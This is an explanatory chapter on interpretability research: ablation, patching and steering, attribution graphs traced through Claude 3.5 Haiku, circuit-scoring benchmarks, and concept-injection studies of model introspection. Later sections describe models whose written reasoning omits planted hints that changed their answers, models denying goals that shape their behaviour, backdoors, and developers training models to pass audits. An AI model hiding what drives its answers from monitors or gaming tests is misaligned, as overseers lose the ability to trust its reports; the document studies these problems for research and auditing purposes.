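Gurnee and colleagues' swaps showed that a model may not use every state that researchers can read. Hu and colleagues cite similar evidence from neuroscience that researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many parts of a person's visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will classify the object. Researchers can test whether a model uses a state by removing it, replacing it with the state from another run, or pushing it in a chosen direction.

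### Removing a component

Ablation means removing one component's contribution, such as the output of an attention head, while the rest of the model runs as usual. It resembles a brain lesion, except that the researcher can undo it. If the model can no longer do a task after the ablation, the component probably mattered for that task.

The researcher still has to put some number in the component's place, because the later layers need a value. Using zero can give misleading results. Suppose a head outputs 9 when the first name in a sentence is the right answer and 11 when the second is, and a later layer responds to whether the value is above 10. Setting the head to zero would then act as a signal for the first name, and a stronger one than a real 9. Setting it to its average of 10 removes the information and stays within the normal range. Researchers also use the head's value from another,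 randomly chosen prompt, which they call resampling.

An ablation that ruins the answer leaves open what the component does, as with the transistors that stopped Donkey Kong.

### Copying a state from another run

Activation patching makes a more limited change. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, then copies a component's activations from one run into the other. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". If Mary gives the apple instead, the answer is "John". Researchers call the run on the original sentence "clean" and the run on the altered one "corrupted". They often score each run as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

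Suppose the score is 3 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run. The researcher copies one head's activations from the clean run into the corrupted one, and the score rises to 2. The normalised effect is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4,

so the head restores 75 per cent of the effect. In terms of probability, "Mary" is about 20 times as likely as "John" in the clean run and about 7 times as likely in the patched run. In the corrupted run, "John" is nearly three times as likely as "Mary".

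The percentages for different components don't have to add up to 100. If two heads both carry the name and the model needs only one of them, copying either one from the clean run into the corrupted run restores the whole effect, so each scores 100 per cent. Copying either one from the corrupted run into the clean run changes nothing. If the model needs both heads, restoring only one has no effect, but corrupting one ruins the answer. Researchers can tell these cases apart by patching in both directions.

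The choice of the second input also affects what the experiment tests. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods, that if the researcher replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name. Hu and colleagues add that patching results can change with how researchers corrupt the input and which score they use.

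Patching can also test a claim about what a state does. People who add 17 and 25 on paper carry a one from the units to the tens, but carry nothing when they add 30 and 47. If a model works the same way, copying the carried value from the second sum into the first should change its answer from 42 to 32, which random damage would be unlikely to produce.

Mueller and colleagues searched for activations that behaved like this in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model. Their best method trains on such swaps to find suitable directions in the activations. For addition, it produced the predicted answer 65 per cent of the time at the best layer. They also used the same method to look for activations that represented the position of the right option in multiple-choice science questions, and it succeeded 84 per cent of the time. The lower score for addition could mean that they missed the carried value,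 or that the model doesn't add by carrying. Across the benchmark, features from sparse autoencoders were no better for this purpose than the individual values in the activations.

### Pushing a state in one direction

Steering adds a scaled direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv.

Here *v* is the direction, often called a steering vector, and α sets the strength. To make a model write more formally, a researcher can compute *v* by averaging the model's activations over formal texts and subtracting the average over informal ones. If the formal average is (2, 5) and the informal average is (4, 1), *v* is (−2, 4). With α = 0.5, adding α*v* to activations of (3, 2) gives (2, 4), which is close to the formal average. With α = 3, the result is (−3, 14), which is far from both averages. To swap one concept for another, as Gurnee and colleagues did with Spanish and French,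 a researcher removes one direction and adds another.

If steering with a vector makes the writing more formal, the model's later layers must respond to that vector. They may not use the same direction when the model writes formally without steering. The vector can also contain other differences between the two sets of texts used to compute it, such as sentence length. Researchers can compare its effect with that of a random vector of the same length, and check whether the steered model can still do unrelated tasks.

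### Two answers traced through Claude

All these experiments need a component to test, and a large model has far too many to test every one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses a method for finding candidates in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic was then selling.

Their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method. The researchers train a second network to reproduce what the model's MLPs do, using features that people can interpret more easily than neurons. For Haiku they used 30 million features. They can then calculate how strongly each feature active on a given prompt promotes or suppresses later features and the answer. They draw this as an attribution graph, in which points represent features and arrows show how one feature influences another. They remove the weaker arrows and manually group features with related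 meanings.

The graph leaves some of Haiku's computation unexplained. The second network doesn't copy the MLPs perfectly, so the researchers add correction terms that nobody can interpret. They also take the attention patterns from Haiku without explaining them. They therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

In one case, Haiku completed the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Haiku might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas promoted features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer. The graph also contained a more direct route, so Haiku seems to have used a shortcut alongside the two steps.

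The researchers then suppressed one group of features at a time. When they suppressed Dallas, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital stayed about the same, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave words that weren't capitals. Finally, they replaced Dallas with Oakland in the sentence to find features for California. They went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This test is the most convincing because the hypothesis predicted one particular answer.

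The other case was a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku had begun the second line. They had expected it to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of that line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In a further test, they suppressed both words and activated a feature for "green". Of the tokens where they tried this, it changed the final word only at the line break.

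The researchers also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other randomly chosen poems. The line ended in the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. One poem about moonlight, for example, came to include "a lone white rabbit". The finished couplets alone would not show when the model Haiku selected the rhyme.

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because Haiku doesn't always plan or because the second network lacked the right features. They published the cases that worked, which show that such mechanisms exist but not how common they are. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended this work, as Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe on the website Neuronpedia.

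Another of the graphs suggests why the search for a carried 1 had limited success. When Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features computed the approximate size of the total, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. If Llama 3.1 adds in a similar way, it may not represent a carried 1.

### When an intervention misleads

Hu and colleagues observed that later parts of a network can partly make up for a disabled attention head. Suppose a head usually adds 2 to the score for the right answer. When a researcher removes it, a later head that had been adding nothing now adds 1.5, so the score falls by only 0.5 and the removed head looks unimportant. If the researcher removes it again but holds the later head at its original value, the score falls by 2. Both figures are useful, because 2 is the head's direct contribution and 0.5 is the overall drop in score when the model runs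 without it.

An answer can also survive an intervention because the model had several routes to it from the start. When Haiku was asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, one set of features linked Jordan to basketball and another promoted naming a sport. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes like these for almost every prompt they investigated. Removing one route may therefore change little, even if that route could have produced the answer alone.

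Interventions can also put a model into a state that it would never reach on its own. Lindsey and colleagues replaced features for antonyms with features for synonyms, so that Haiku would give a word meaning "small" instead of "large". They set the synonym features to six times their strength in an ordinary request for a synonym, and the answer changed only at about four times that ordinary strength. In the Dallas experiment, they needed stronger changes when they substituted places that weren't American states. These results show what the model can be made to do, but a very strong intervention could work through connections that play little part in its normal behaviour.

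Patching reduces this problem because the new values come from a real run of the model, but combining them with the states of a different run may still be unnatural. For example, a head's output from a sentence about John giving an apple is passed to layers that are processing a sentence about Mary giving it, and there may be no single sentence that produces both states.

Patching is also an unreliable guide to which layers to edit. Some early methods for changing a fact used patching to find the layers that best restored the model's answer, then changed the weights there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that these patching results did not help predict the best layer to edit. They could overwrite a fact by changing layers other than those where patching had suggested the model stored it. This is possible because patching shows where information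 passes through the model during a run, and an edit can change the final answer at other points along the way.

### Scoring whole circuits

To test a proposed circuit, researchers replace the signals from everything outside it and see whether the circuit can still do the task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested whether each of six published circuits preserved the behaviour, whether the behaviour was confined to the circuit and whether the circuit contained unnecessary parts. Circuits that people had built into a network passed, while those that researchers had discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

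Researchers also test circuits on new prompts and compare them with randomly chosen circuits. Researchers who label features by hand should settle the labels before they see the results, as Lindsey and colleagues did, because otherwise they could easily choose labels that make an intervention look successful.

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark measures how much of the model's behaviour a circuit preserves, or its faithfulness, with a formula like the one for patching:

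faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full − empty).

"Empty" is the score when the researcher replaces everything, and "full" is the score of the unaltered model. If the empty score is −1, the full score is 3 and the circuit's score is 2, faithfulness is again 0.75. The benchmark includes four kinds of task and four language models. For each method, Mueller and colleagues tested circuits containing from 0.1 per cent to all of the model's connections, and averaged how far faithfulness was from 1.

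Patching every connection separately takes too long in a large model, so most methods estimate the effects from gradients. These estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose a score equals an activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. Changing the activation from 3 to 0 lowers the score by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimated change is zero. Averaging the slopes at 3, 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 and 0 gives 0.4, and multiplying that by the activation's change of −3 gives −1.2, which is much closer to the true change of −1. The improved methods in the table take averages like this, either by blending the two inputs in steps or by blending their activations.

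| Method | Finding a known circuit (1 is best) | Names, GPT-2 (0 is best) | Names, Qwen 2.5 (0 is best) | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 (0 is best) | Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run | Not run |
| Simple gradient estimate | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
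| Averaged over blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Averaged over blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

The first column of scores comes from a small network that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit. Each score is the chance that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. Patching each connection did worse than random choice here, although it measures every effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this method because it is slow. They also note that it measures connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of changing many together. The example of two heads, either of which is enough, shows how this can happen.

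In a later competition on the same benchmark, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from combining several methods and from discarding unstable connections. One team recalculated each connection's effect on different samples of prompts and dropped the connections that sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. With two other changes, this gave scores of 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.01 for Qwen on the names task. But on simple multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, the same approach did worse than the simple gradient estimate, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.09.

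The combined methods did best on another measure, which gives circuits a higher score the more strongly they favour the right answer. On the names task with GPT-2, the best combination scored 2.43, while circuits that matched the whole model at every size would score about 1. A circuit can favour the right answer more strongly than the model does if it leaves out components that work against that answer. Such a circuit may be useful for improving performance, but it explains the model's behaviour poorly because the omitted components are part of the model.

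Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, question whether faithfulness scores can identify the better circuit. Measuring faithfulness involves replacing the signals outside a circuit, which also changes the inputs to the components inside it. A circuit might therefore score well because it is robust to these changes, not because it works as it does in the full model. The researchers scored pairs of equal-sized circuits for faithfulness on 100 prompts, then checked which circuit in each pair gave better answers on 100 others. In most tasks, a better answer meant one that matched the full model's, even if the model was wrong.

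Across four methods for finding circuits, the circuit with worse answers had the better faithfulness score in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs. The rate depended heavily on which replacement values were used. One test compared altered versions of a published circuit on a task where the model had to name a year later than a given one. When the replacement values came from other prompts, the worse circuit scored better in 4.4 per cent of pairs. When they were zeros, it scored better in 53.4 per cent, and in those pairs it gave a valid later year 25.5 percentage points less often than the other circuit on average.

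When Geng and colleagues restored some signals from the unaltered model, they reversed the preference in 96 of 100 such cases. This is good evidence that the replacements contributed to the errors, although the researchers had selected cases in which the error persisted. Their own standard has a related weakness. They measured which circuit gave better answers while replacing everything outside it with values from other prompts, so even the better circuit might work differently in the full model. A circuit can therefore pass a standard test and still be the wrong explanation. Certifying its size is a separate problem, because it requires a large number of interventions.

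### Described, learned and imposed states

Researchers can also give a model a state and see how its behaviour changes without intervening on its activations. Some tell it a distressing story or let it fail repeatedly, then describe it as anxious or helpless. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, argue that what such a study can show depends on whether the state was induced by description, by consequences or by perturbation.

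In people, the way a fear was learned can matter even when the response looks the same. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which some participants received shocks after seeing a face, some watched another person receive them, and some only heard that the face predicted a shock. All three groups showed fear when they could see the face. When the face appeared too briefly for them to see consciously, those who had only been told about the shock no longer reacted.

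Description means that the input names or portrays the state. In a study by Ben-Zion and colleagues, GPT-4 answered a clinical anxiety questionnaire. Its score was low at first, rose after it read about a traumatic event such as a car accident, and fell partway back after it read a relaxation text. GPT-4 may have entered a state like anxiety, or it may have continued the text in the way its training data made likely. To test whether the scores could be used to distinguish these explanations, Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers to predict a person's score after reading the same texts. Their predictions matched both the direction and the size of the rise and fall in GPT-4's score.

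This means the questionnaire results are no evidence that GPT-4 had such a state, though it doesn't show that GPT-4 lacked one, because a model with the state would give the same answers. Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment on newer models and found that the relaxation text lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by more than any forecast. They suggest looking inside the model for the reason.

Consequences are the outcomes of the machine's own actions, such as rewards or tools that fail, and nothing in the input describes the state. This is the closest of the three to what behaviour analysts do with animals. In an earlier experiment, Schulz trained identical copies of a small language model in pairs. Both copies in a pair took the same actions and earned the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs.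 Because the copies were otherwise the same, the difference must have come from their histories.

The result could still come partly from text the model had read about people who lack control. To check this, researchers can take a copy of the model from before the training, describe the whole history to it in words, and give it the same test. If the description alone produces the change, the experience may have added nothing. Schulz had not yet run this check. Researchers can avoid the problem by using agents that have never been trained on language, though such agents may have little in common with a language model.

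Perturbation means changing the weights or activations directly, as in ablation and steering. The input can stay the same, so a difference in input cannot explain the difference in behaviour. This makes perturbation the best way to show that a particular internal state affects what the model does. It does not show that any ordinary experience would produce that state. The perturbation may also have damaged the model in general. For example, if a model stops pursuing rewards after an ablation, the researcher should check that it can still do unrelated tasks before comparing it to a depressed patient.

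In steering, a researcher changes the model's activations directly, but usually calculates the steering vector from texts about the state or from answers that express it. A vector for anxiety might therefore make the model play an anxious character it has learned from stories. To test this, a researcher could find an internal feature for the character, remove it, and see whether the anxious behaviour remains.

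Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies that described a machine in psychiatric terms or induced a comparable state. Researchers induced the state by description alone in 22 studies, by description and consequences in three, by consequences alone in six and by perturbation in five. They induced no state in the other seven. No study of a machine trained on text included a forecast or a test of a copy that had only been told the history. Two language models classified the studies and no person checked their work, but the models agreed on how the state was induced, if at all, in 41 of the 43.

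Even a real change inside a machine may fit more than one theory of the corresponding human disorder. Schulz and Scheuber discuss two explanations of why some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder keep repeating an action that no longer brings any benefit. These people may have a poor grasp of what the action achieves, or a habit may override what they know. To test this, an experimenter could train an agent to respond to a cue for a reward, make the reward worthless, and then disable the pathway that links the cue directly to the response. The useless responses should stop if habit causes them, but continue if the agent has a poor grasp of what its actions achieve. Nobody has run this experiment, and it would need an agent in which the direct pathway can be separated from the one that uses knowledge of what actions achieve, which current models rarely allow.

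## Whether a machine's reports about its own states can be trusted

A researcher with full access to a model's internal states can test its reports by putting a chosen state into the model and then asking about it. When GPT-4 filled in an anxiety questionnaire, nobody could check its answers because nobody knew what state it was in. Psychologists have the same problem with people, because they can rarely produce a particular thought or feeling and then compare it with what the person reports. Surgeons who stimulate an awake patient's brain come close, but they cannot choose what the patient thinks.

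### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used concept injection, a form of steering, on Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic published the first version of the study in October 2025. To find a direction for "bread", Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations at one layer just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for other words.

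Lindsey then began a new conversation unrelated to bread. In the prompt, he explained that a researcher could inject thoughts into the model and would do so on some trials. He asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the bread direction at the same layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply. On control trials, he added nothing.

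Another Claude model scored the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent, claim to detect an injected thought, name the right concept, and make the claim before mentioning the concept. The order mattered because a model that had just written "bread" for no reason could infer from its own text that a thought had been injected.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded in about 20 per cent of injection trials at the best layer and strength. With 50 concepts, that figure has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, and choosing the best setting after seeing the results probably inflates it. None of the commercial Claude models raised a false alarm in 100 control trials, although the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.

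The best layer for the injection was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Opus detected nothing when the injection was too weak, and the concept dominated its response when the injection was too strong. After a strong injection of "dust", for example, Opus described a speck of dust as though it could see one. It sometimes denied detecting a thought that was plainly affecting its response, as when it added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

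The results also depended on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether Opus was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that Opus had noticed the injected concept. Schulz and Scheuber describe a related problem in research on people, who may guess what an experimenter expects and act accordingly. Such guessing alone can't explain Lindsey's main result, because the control trials used the same prompt.

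### Saying the word and noticing the injection

When a model correctly names a concept that was injected into its internal states, this is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Adding a direction for bread makes the model more likely to write "bread" whatever the subject, so a model that has begun "I detect an injected thought about" will often finish the sentence correctly. It is harder to explain in this way why a model correctly answers "yes" when asked whether a thought was injected, because nothing about bread makes "yes" more likely than "no".

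A model inclined to say "bread" might still answer "yes" because claiming to detect a thought lets it mention bread. To test this, Lindsey told Opus to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus could then say "bread" whichever answer it gave, and it still detected injections in 18 per cent of 50 trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test of two open models, which were promised a reward for detecting an injection but a penalty for mentioning any concept. The models still detected some injections and raised no false alarms.

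An injection might instead make a model say "yes" to everything. Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking Opus unrelated questions it normally answered with "no", and it did not say "yes" more often. But according to *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), a general shift towards "yes" fully explains the apparent detection in the small open models it covers.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models. At the best layer, Qwen reported detecting an injection in 53.9 per cent of usable replies and Llama in 31.7 per cent. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

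The researchers also asked Qwen absurd questions in a similar format. At one of the settings where detection worked well, it claimed in 29 per cent of cases to feel that it had hands, and agreed in 16.3 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect its own injected thoughts more often than either, so a bias towards "yes" explains only part of the result at that setting. At many other layers, bias could explain the whole result, because injections made Qwen say that another model had an injected thought as often as they made it say so of itself.

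Qwen was also much better at detecting an injection than at naming the injected concept. When it named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. Correct names usually came later in the reply than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped steering at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected about as many injections as before but mentioned the right concept much less often at later layers. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the model detects that something is unusual, but not what it is, and then guesses. They compared this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people often invent reasons for their choices.

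### An unusual state or an altered one

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even correct detection may have little to do with a model monitoring itself. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding prompts in which they told the model it was obsessed with some concept, without intervening on its activations.

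Two of the models tested, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights and Qwen 3 with 32 billion, reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some correct detections and very few false alarms. But both often reported an injected thought when the researchers had changed only the prompt. Adding a separate answer option for a changed prompt did not help. Llama performed near chance and favoured the answer that someone had altered its activations, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

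This is strong evidence that these models cannot tell where an unusual state came from. It is weaker evidence that they cannot detect the state, since a prompt about an obsession presumably changes the activations too. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing their source. Their stricter standard is that a model must represent something about its own representations, not merely react to them. For example, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could be very accurate without understanding its own message.

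In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) count a report as introspective if it depends on the internal change and does not simply put that change into words, so they do not treat anomaly detection as a rival to introspection. They gave models a text with ten labelled tokens and either injected a concept at one of them or injected nothing. The model had to give the label of the altered token or answer "none", so neither naming the concept nor a general tendency to say "yes" would help. The researchers took the answer from the scores for the first output token, so the model could not draw on text it had already written.

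The table shows average accuracy over six ways of labelling the tokens, with the lowest and highest figures in brackets. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 per cent of the time.

| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 4 billion weights | 54% (44–65%) | 89% (73–97%) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 44% (27–72%) | 63% (13–97%) |
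| Gemma 3, 12 billion weights | 66% (39–84%) | 88% (50–100%) |

Accuracy fell below 10 per cent when Zou and colleagues injected random directions of the same size, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the result. But they had kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, and at worst Llama claimed an injection in 87 per cent of the trials without one. These small models can locate some changes, but a researcher who did not already know the answer could not rely on their reports.

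*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) raises a further doubt about using random directions as controls. A random direction can be the same size as a concept direction but disrupt the model's computation by a different amount. A fair control would match both the size and the disruption.

### How a model comes to answer yes

Macar, Yang and colleagues looked for the computation behind the answer in a version of Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights. By default, certain features in its later layers promote the answer "No". An injected concept activates many features in earlier layers, which suppress these "gate" features and allow the model to say "Yes". When the researchers reset the most important gate features to the values they had in a run without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Gemma could still often name the concept if the researchers wrote the start of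 a positive reply for it, which is further evidence that noticing and naming use different mechanisms.

Zou and colleagues found a similar division in their smaller models. One group of attention heads affected whether the model reported any position, and one or two later heads helped select which one. When the researchers made those later heads attend to a different token, the models most often reported that token's position instead.

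Training history helps to explain the low detection rates. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it claimed to detect an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. Macar, Yang and colleagues compared checkpoints of another model, Olmo 3.1, and found that it learned to tell whether there was an injection only during training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Assistant training may also teach models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction behind Gemma's refusals, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

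A model's answer can leave out information that a read-out of its internal states finds. Lederman and Mahowald used the logit lens on trials where their models denied detecting anything. In the middle layers, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times its usual level, but later layers suppressed it. The wording of the prompt can also greatly affect a model's answer. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving models a document about how introspection might work in them greatly improved detection in one, but reduced another's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent.

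### Reports about how a model did something

Researchers also ask models to explain how they reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by working out the approximate total and the last digit separately. But when asked how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Their attribution graph was incomplete, so Haiku may also have used a carried 1 in some way the graph didn't show, but its explanation mentioned neither of the routes in the graph. Haiku presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, much as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects relied on common theories about why people make choices.

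In another experiment, Lindsey showed Opus 4.1 a sentence unrelated to bread, asked for the first word that came to mind, and filled in the answer "bread" himself. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied that it was an accident. If he had injected "bread" into its activations while it read the sentence, it apologised less often and sometimes invented a reason for the word. Injecting an unrelated word, or injecting "bread" only after the reply, did not have this effect.

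The experiment resembles the one in which Johansson and colleagues swapped photographs of faces, except that Lindsey could also alter the earlier state that the model seemed to use. Opus apparently based its claim about its intention partly on its earlier activations, but its explanation of that intention could still be false.

A good test of self-knowledge is whether a model describes itself better than a well-informed outsider could. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that results so far are mixed. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations, and it did so better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. Song and colleagues found that models also predict similar models well, and that a model had no further advantage in predicting itself.

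Singh and colleagues found that a model didn't need self-knowledge to succeed at one task that seemed to test for it. In that task, Ji-An and colleagues had used a model's activations to label sentences, shown the model some of the labelled sentences, and asked it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues gave simple classifiers only the values for the input tokens before the first layer had processed them. These classifiers did at least as well as the model, so the model could have worked out the labels from the sentences.

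### Written reasoning as a report

A model's written reasoning can omit something that affected its answer, though many people read it as a record of how the model reached that answer. Researchers can test for such omissions by adding a hint to the prompt. Suppose a model normally answers B to a question, but changes to C when the prompt includes a professor's preference for C. If the written reasoning supports C without mentioning the professor, it has omitted the hint's effect on the answer.

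By testing many questions, researchers can calculate how often a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed its answer. For example, if a hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 12 of those cases, the rate is 30 per cent. Researchers also need to run the questions again without the hint, because random sampling alone will change some answers. They can do all this by controlling the input, without looking inside the model.

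*Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which models used planted hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning texts. In an earlier experiment, the correct answer always came first in the prompt's worked examples, and models became more likely to choose the first option.

Written reasoning can affect a model's answer, as Bogdan and colleagues' resampling showed, and still be incomplete. In the hint experiments, the hint also affected the answer, but the model usually didn't mention it. Someone who monitors written reasoning may therefore catch a plan that the model spells out, but cannot treat a factor's absence from the reasoning as evidence that it didn't affect the answer.

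### Training accurate reports

A researcher who injects a state into a model knows exactly when it is there, and can reward the model for reporting the state only when it is present. Parents teaching a child to name pain lack this knowledge because they cannot observe the pain.

This kind of training works well for injected concepts. Macar, Yang and colleagues cite work by Rivera and Africa, whose fine-tuned models detected up to 95.5 per cent of injections and named 71.2 per cent of the concepts, with no false alarms. The test concepts had not appeared in training. The fine-tuning also made the models worse at refusing requests.

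Macar, Yang and colleagues made a much smaller change to Gemma, training a single list of values that they added to its activations on every run. They trained the list on 400 concepts, and detection of 100 others rose by 74.7 percentage points, again without false alarms. They think the change mainly made Gemma more willing to report what it could already detect. Singh and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may instead give a model a new mechanism for one task, in which case success would reveal little about models without that fine-tuning.

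Trained models are useful for checking an experiment. If a test finds no self-knowledge, the researcher needs to know that it would have found some. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* did this with a model trained to detect steering, and scored it by

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that cannot tell the two kinds of trial apart scores zero. The trained model scored 5.15, the score that a hit rate of 99.5 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent would give.

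Training on injected states may not improve reports about states that arise in ordinary use. Plunkett and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by fine-tuning models to make choices using randomly assigned priorities, such as weighting price twice as heavily as size. Lindsey recounts that the models could report these priorities accurately without seeing their own choices, and that training improved their reports. This is good evidence of self-knowledge because the models could not have guessed random priorities from common sense. But a model might have stored the priorities as facts about itself and reported those, without observing anything as it chose.

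Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, studied a neural system that learns from interventions on itself. It disables or replaces some of its own parts, records how its performance changes, and trains a "self-model" to predict the effects of interventions it has not tried. In one test network, Tomaszewski built certain parts to be important or interchangeable but did not give the system this information.

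The system's average prediction error fell from 0.0335 with 4 experiments on pairs of parts to 0.0148 with 56. In a separate test, scrambling the records of which intervention had produced which result raised the error from 0.0138 to 0.0740, so the self-model depended on real information about the network. The system learned to recognise spare parts, but did not reliably find parts that worked only in combination.

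Using the self-model to choose changes to the network worked better than choosing at random, but not significantly better than using the recorded results directly. In a larger test on image recognition, it made the network no more robust than searching directly for repairs did. These systems did not report in words, and an outside researcher with the same experimental results could presumably train the same predictor. The work shows that a system can learn accurately how it is organised by experiment, much as an interpretability researcher would, but it does not show that the system has any special access to its current states.

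### Access and experience

Lindsey sets out four conditions for what he calls introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that dependence must not run through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the state as its own before reporting it, rather than simply output the injected word. Concept injection can test the first three directly, but Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth.

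A model that met all four criteria would have access to some of its own states, meaning it could use information about them to answer questions. Whether this has anything to do with experience depends on which theory of consciousness is right. Some philosophers think a state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state, so they would consider such access very important. Others think consciousness requires a biological body and would consider it irrelevant. Lindsey advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from his results.

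*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) directly tests models' self-reports, using a state that would matter morally if it involved feeling. The experiments injected a direction for pain into language models. This changed the models' behaviour, and a read-out could still find the direction where the answer formed. But when asked, the models hardly ever reported the state more often than in matched control conditions, and the largest excess was 2.2 percentage points. After training, a model could name the state without error.

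The low rate of reports does not show that the state was absent, since the read-out found it. The perfect reports after training do not show that the model felt anything, because researchers could presumably have trained it to call the same direction by an unrelated word such as "Tuesday". A child who had learned the wrong word for a toothache would still be in pain, and other people would have good reason to think so, because the child's behaviour and nervous system are like their own.

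## Whether internal access finds what behavioural tests miss

A model can deny having a goal that affects its behaviour, so an investigator who suspects one has to test the model's behaviour more thoroughly or examine its internal states. The choice matters because outsiders usually need the developer's permission to examine a commercial model's internal states.

### The case against relying on outputs

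Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only collect outputs cannot carry out a rigorous audit. One bad output proves that a fault exists, but good outputs cannot prove that there is none, because auditors cannot try every input. They have to guess which inputs matter, and they could easily miss a backdoor, a harmful response that appears only after an unusual trigger.

A developer who knows the behavioural tests can train a model to pass them without correcting the underlying fault. Auditors may also be testing a service with filters that block some requests and replies, in which case the outputs don't show whether the model or a filter prevented a harmful answer.

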